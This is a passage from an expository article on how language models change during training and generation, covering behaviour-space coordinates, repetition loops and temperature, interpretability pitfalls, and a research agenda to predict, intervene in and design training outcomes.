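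Changing the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, also breaks the path in behaviour space if the coordinates are token probabilities, because a word such as "unhappy" may be one token under the old tokeniser and two under the new one. The log-probability of a whole text remains comparable, so Oyama and colleagues can use log-likelihood vectors to place models with different vocabularies on the same map.

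Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher, and the two often have different architectures. The student starts from its own random weights, so its path doesn't continue the teacher's in either space, although it may end near the teacher in behaviour space. Networks with different architectures can behave very similarly. Simon and colleagues describe convolutional and transformer-based image generators that produced nearly identical images from the same random noise.

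Another approach is to look for coordinates that don't depend on the architecture. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, use two numbers that describe the activations for a document at a given layer. Let δ be the difference between the document's average activation and the average for other documents, and let C be the covariance of the activations within the document. The two numbers are

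u = |δ|² / √(tr C²),  d = (tr C)² / tr C²

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first measures how clearly the document stands out from others, and the second estimates how many directions the activations within it use. If the variance is equal in three directions, d is 3, and if the variances are 8, 1 and 1, d is about 1.5. Rotating or rescaling the activations changes neither number.

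Each model traces a path on this map as a document passes through its layers. Eight trained models from five families, with 28 to 48 layers, all ended near u = 1.08 and d = 117. Most of 156 networks with random weights drifted away from that region. In Pythia-1.4B, the layers began to pull nearby states towards the region during training. The map therefore separates trained networks from untrained ones. But the trained models typically differed from their average by only about 20%, so the map leaves out most of what distinguishes one trained model from another.

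### Movement during use

In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, from November 2026, Farid describes a language model as three coupled processes. One runs over depth, as each layer ℓ updates the activations:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ))

Training updates the weights. During generation, the model gives each possible next token a score z, picks one with probability proportional to e^(z/T), and adds it to the text it reads next. Raising the temperature T makes unlikely tokens more common.

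The processes are nested. Generating each token takes a full pass through the layers, and so does each training step, though usually on text from the dataset instead of the model's own output. Generation does not change the weights, so a model stays at a single point on its training path while it writes.

A model's behaviour can change substantially as it generates text. When Farid had GPT-2 always choose its top-scoring token, 37 of 40 prompts led to an endless loop of repeated text. The loops also became harder to leave. At the point in each cycle where the repeated token's lead over the next-best token was smallest, the median score gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. If the model instead sampled between just those two tokens at temperature 0.5, its chance of escaping at that point would fall from 33% to 0.9% and then 0.07%. The weights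 stayed the same throughout, so the growing text caused this change.

The sampling temperature isn't part of a checkpoint either, but it strongly affects the text a model writes. By automatic measures of repetition and surprise, 82% of GPT-2's texts were coherent at T = 0.8, but fewer than 25% were at 0.6 or 0.9. A probe set of fixed texts can't show this effect, because it tests how the model continues other people's writing. One could also have each checkpoint write from fixed prompts at several temperatures and add the results to its coordinates.

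A path over training steps also omits how a signal changes from layer to layer. Farid measured how much a layer can stretch a small disturbance, relative to the growth of the activations. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, the average for a single layer rose from about twofold to tenfold during training and was still rising at the end. The stretch across the whole stack settled at a little over threefold per layer within the first 3% of training, because the directions that successive layers stretched most became less aligned. These measurements used short contexts and only eight prompts.

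Training and generation aren't completely separate. A simplified attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent on examples in the prompt, so a stack of layers can carry out a kind of training while the weights stay fixed. Developers also sometimes train a model on text it has generated, which makes generation part of training.

### Can a fixed space contain anything new?

Choosing an architecture fixes a parameter space that already contains every model training could produce. Behaviour space likewise already contains every behaviour those models could have. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines a language model as a function that gives every finite string a score for each possible next symbol. A probe set of all finite strings would therefore capture every next-symbol prediction, but its infinitely many axes would still all exist before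 training began.

In this picture, "new" can mean that a run reaches a region it hadn't reached before, or that it starts moving along a direction that had been almost inactive. The second output in the earlier pair of toy models was new in the latter sense, because its axis existed from the start but the output hardly moved until the first copy had nearly reached its target. Novelty in these senses isn't trivial, because a point can be hard to reach even if it was always in the space. Every book, for example, is a point in the space of all strings of letters, but that doesn't make it easy to write. The study of trajectories is largely about which points training reaches, and when.

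The more serious difficulty is that we can't tell from the axes what a direction means. If the log-probabilities of 40 probe sentences rise and those of 60 others fall, the model may have become more polite or better at French, or the pattern may have no simple description. Simon and colleagues accept that a mechanics of learning is too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own. They look to interpretability research for the meaning, though they list a formal definition of a learned feature as one of the field's open problems. Persona vectors are an example of how this can work, because each direction is named from the contrasting instructions researchers used to find it.

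People can also see meaning that isn't there. Biderman and colleagues point out that two popular tools give plausible interpretations even of networks with random weights: sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of features, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most. They recommend comparing a trained model with its own random starting point and checking whether an interpretation predicts behaviour on new kinds of input. The attention patterns in the bracket task passed the second check, but showing that they cause the behaviour would also require an intervention.

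### Predict, intervene, design

In a position paper for ICML 2026, Biderman and colleagues propose three increasingly demanding signs that researchers are beginning to understand training. The first is being able to predict a property of a model before the run ends, and ideally before it starts. The second is being able to recognise that a run is going wrong and redirect it. The third is being able to choose a property in advance and design a procedure that reliably produces it.

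Researchers have made the most progress in predicting the loss. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs, forecast a large model's final loss reasonably well from its size and computing budget. Laboratories use them to plan runs and to notice when one falls behind. Researchers have extended the method to some benchmark scores. But a good fit doesn't explain why the loss follows these formulas, and according to Simon and colleagues, no one can yet derive their exponents from first principles in realistic settings.

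Theory has helped more with choosing the learning rate. Under a scheme called μP, which sets how learning rates and initial weights scale with a network's width, the best base learning rate stays nearly constant as the network gets wider. Engineers can therefore tune it on a narrow model and use it for a wide one. The mathematics describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

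Attempts to predict memorisation have had mixed results. The researchers who built Pythia predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods confirmed the prediction. They also tried to forecast which sequences a large model would memorise. Partly trained versions of the large model predicted this better than fully trained smaller models, but the researchers judged the method insufficient, and the problem is still open. Surprisingly, models absorb text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that.

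Researchers have discovered much else only after training. OpenFold, a network that predicts protein structures, seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, and its early predictions resemble flattened versions of its final ones. Biderman and colleagues ask whether existing theories of simplicity bias could have predicted this. Most accounts of circuits also describe finished models, and nobody has yet used the LLC to forecast a transition.

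A few interventions have succeeded. In one study that Biderman and colleagues cite, researchers changed when a language model developed an internal representation of syntax and confirmed that this representation led to a later jump in its grammatical ability. Noticing an unwanted bias during a run and rebalancing the data in time to correct it is still mostly a proposal.

Biderman and colleagues also use social bias to illustrate how much work remains on design. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to depict women in each profession in the proportions recorded by US labour statistics. Training on images with the same proportions isn't enough, and the researchers know of no training method that achieves the goal. When DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left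 the bias in the model.
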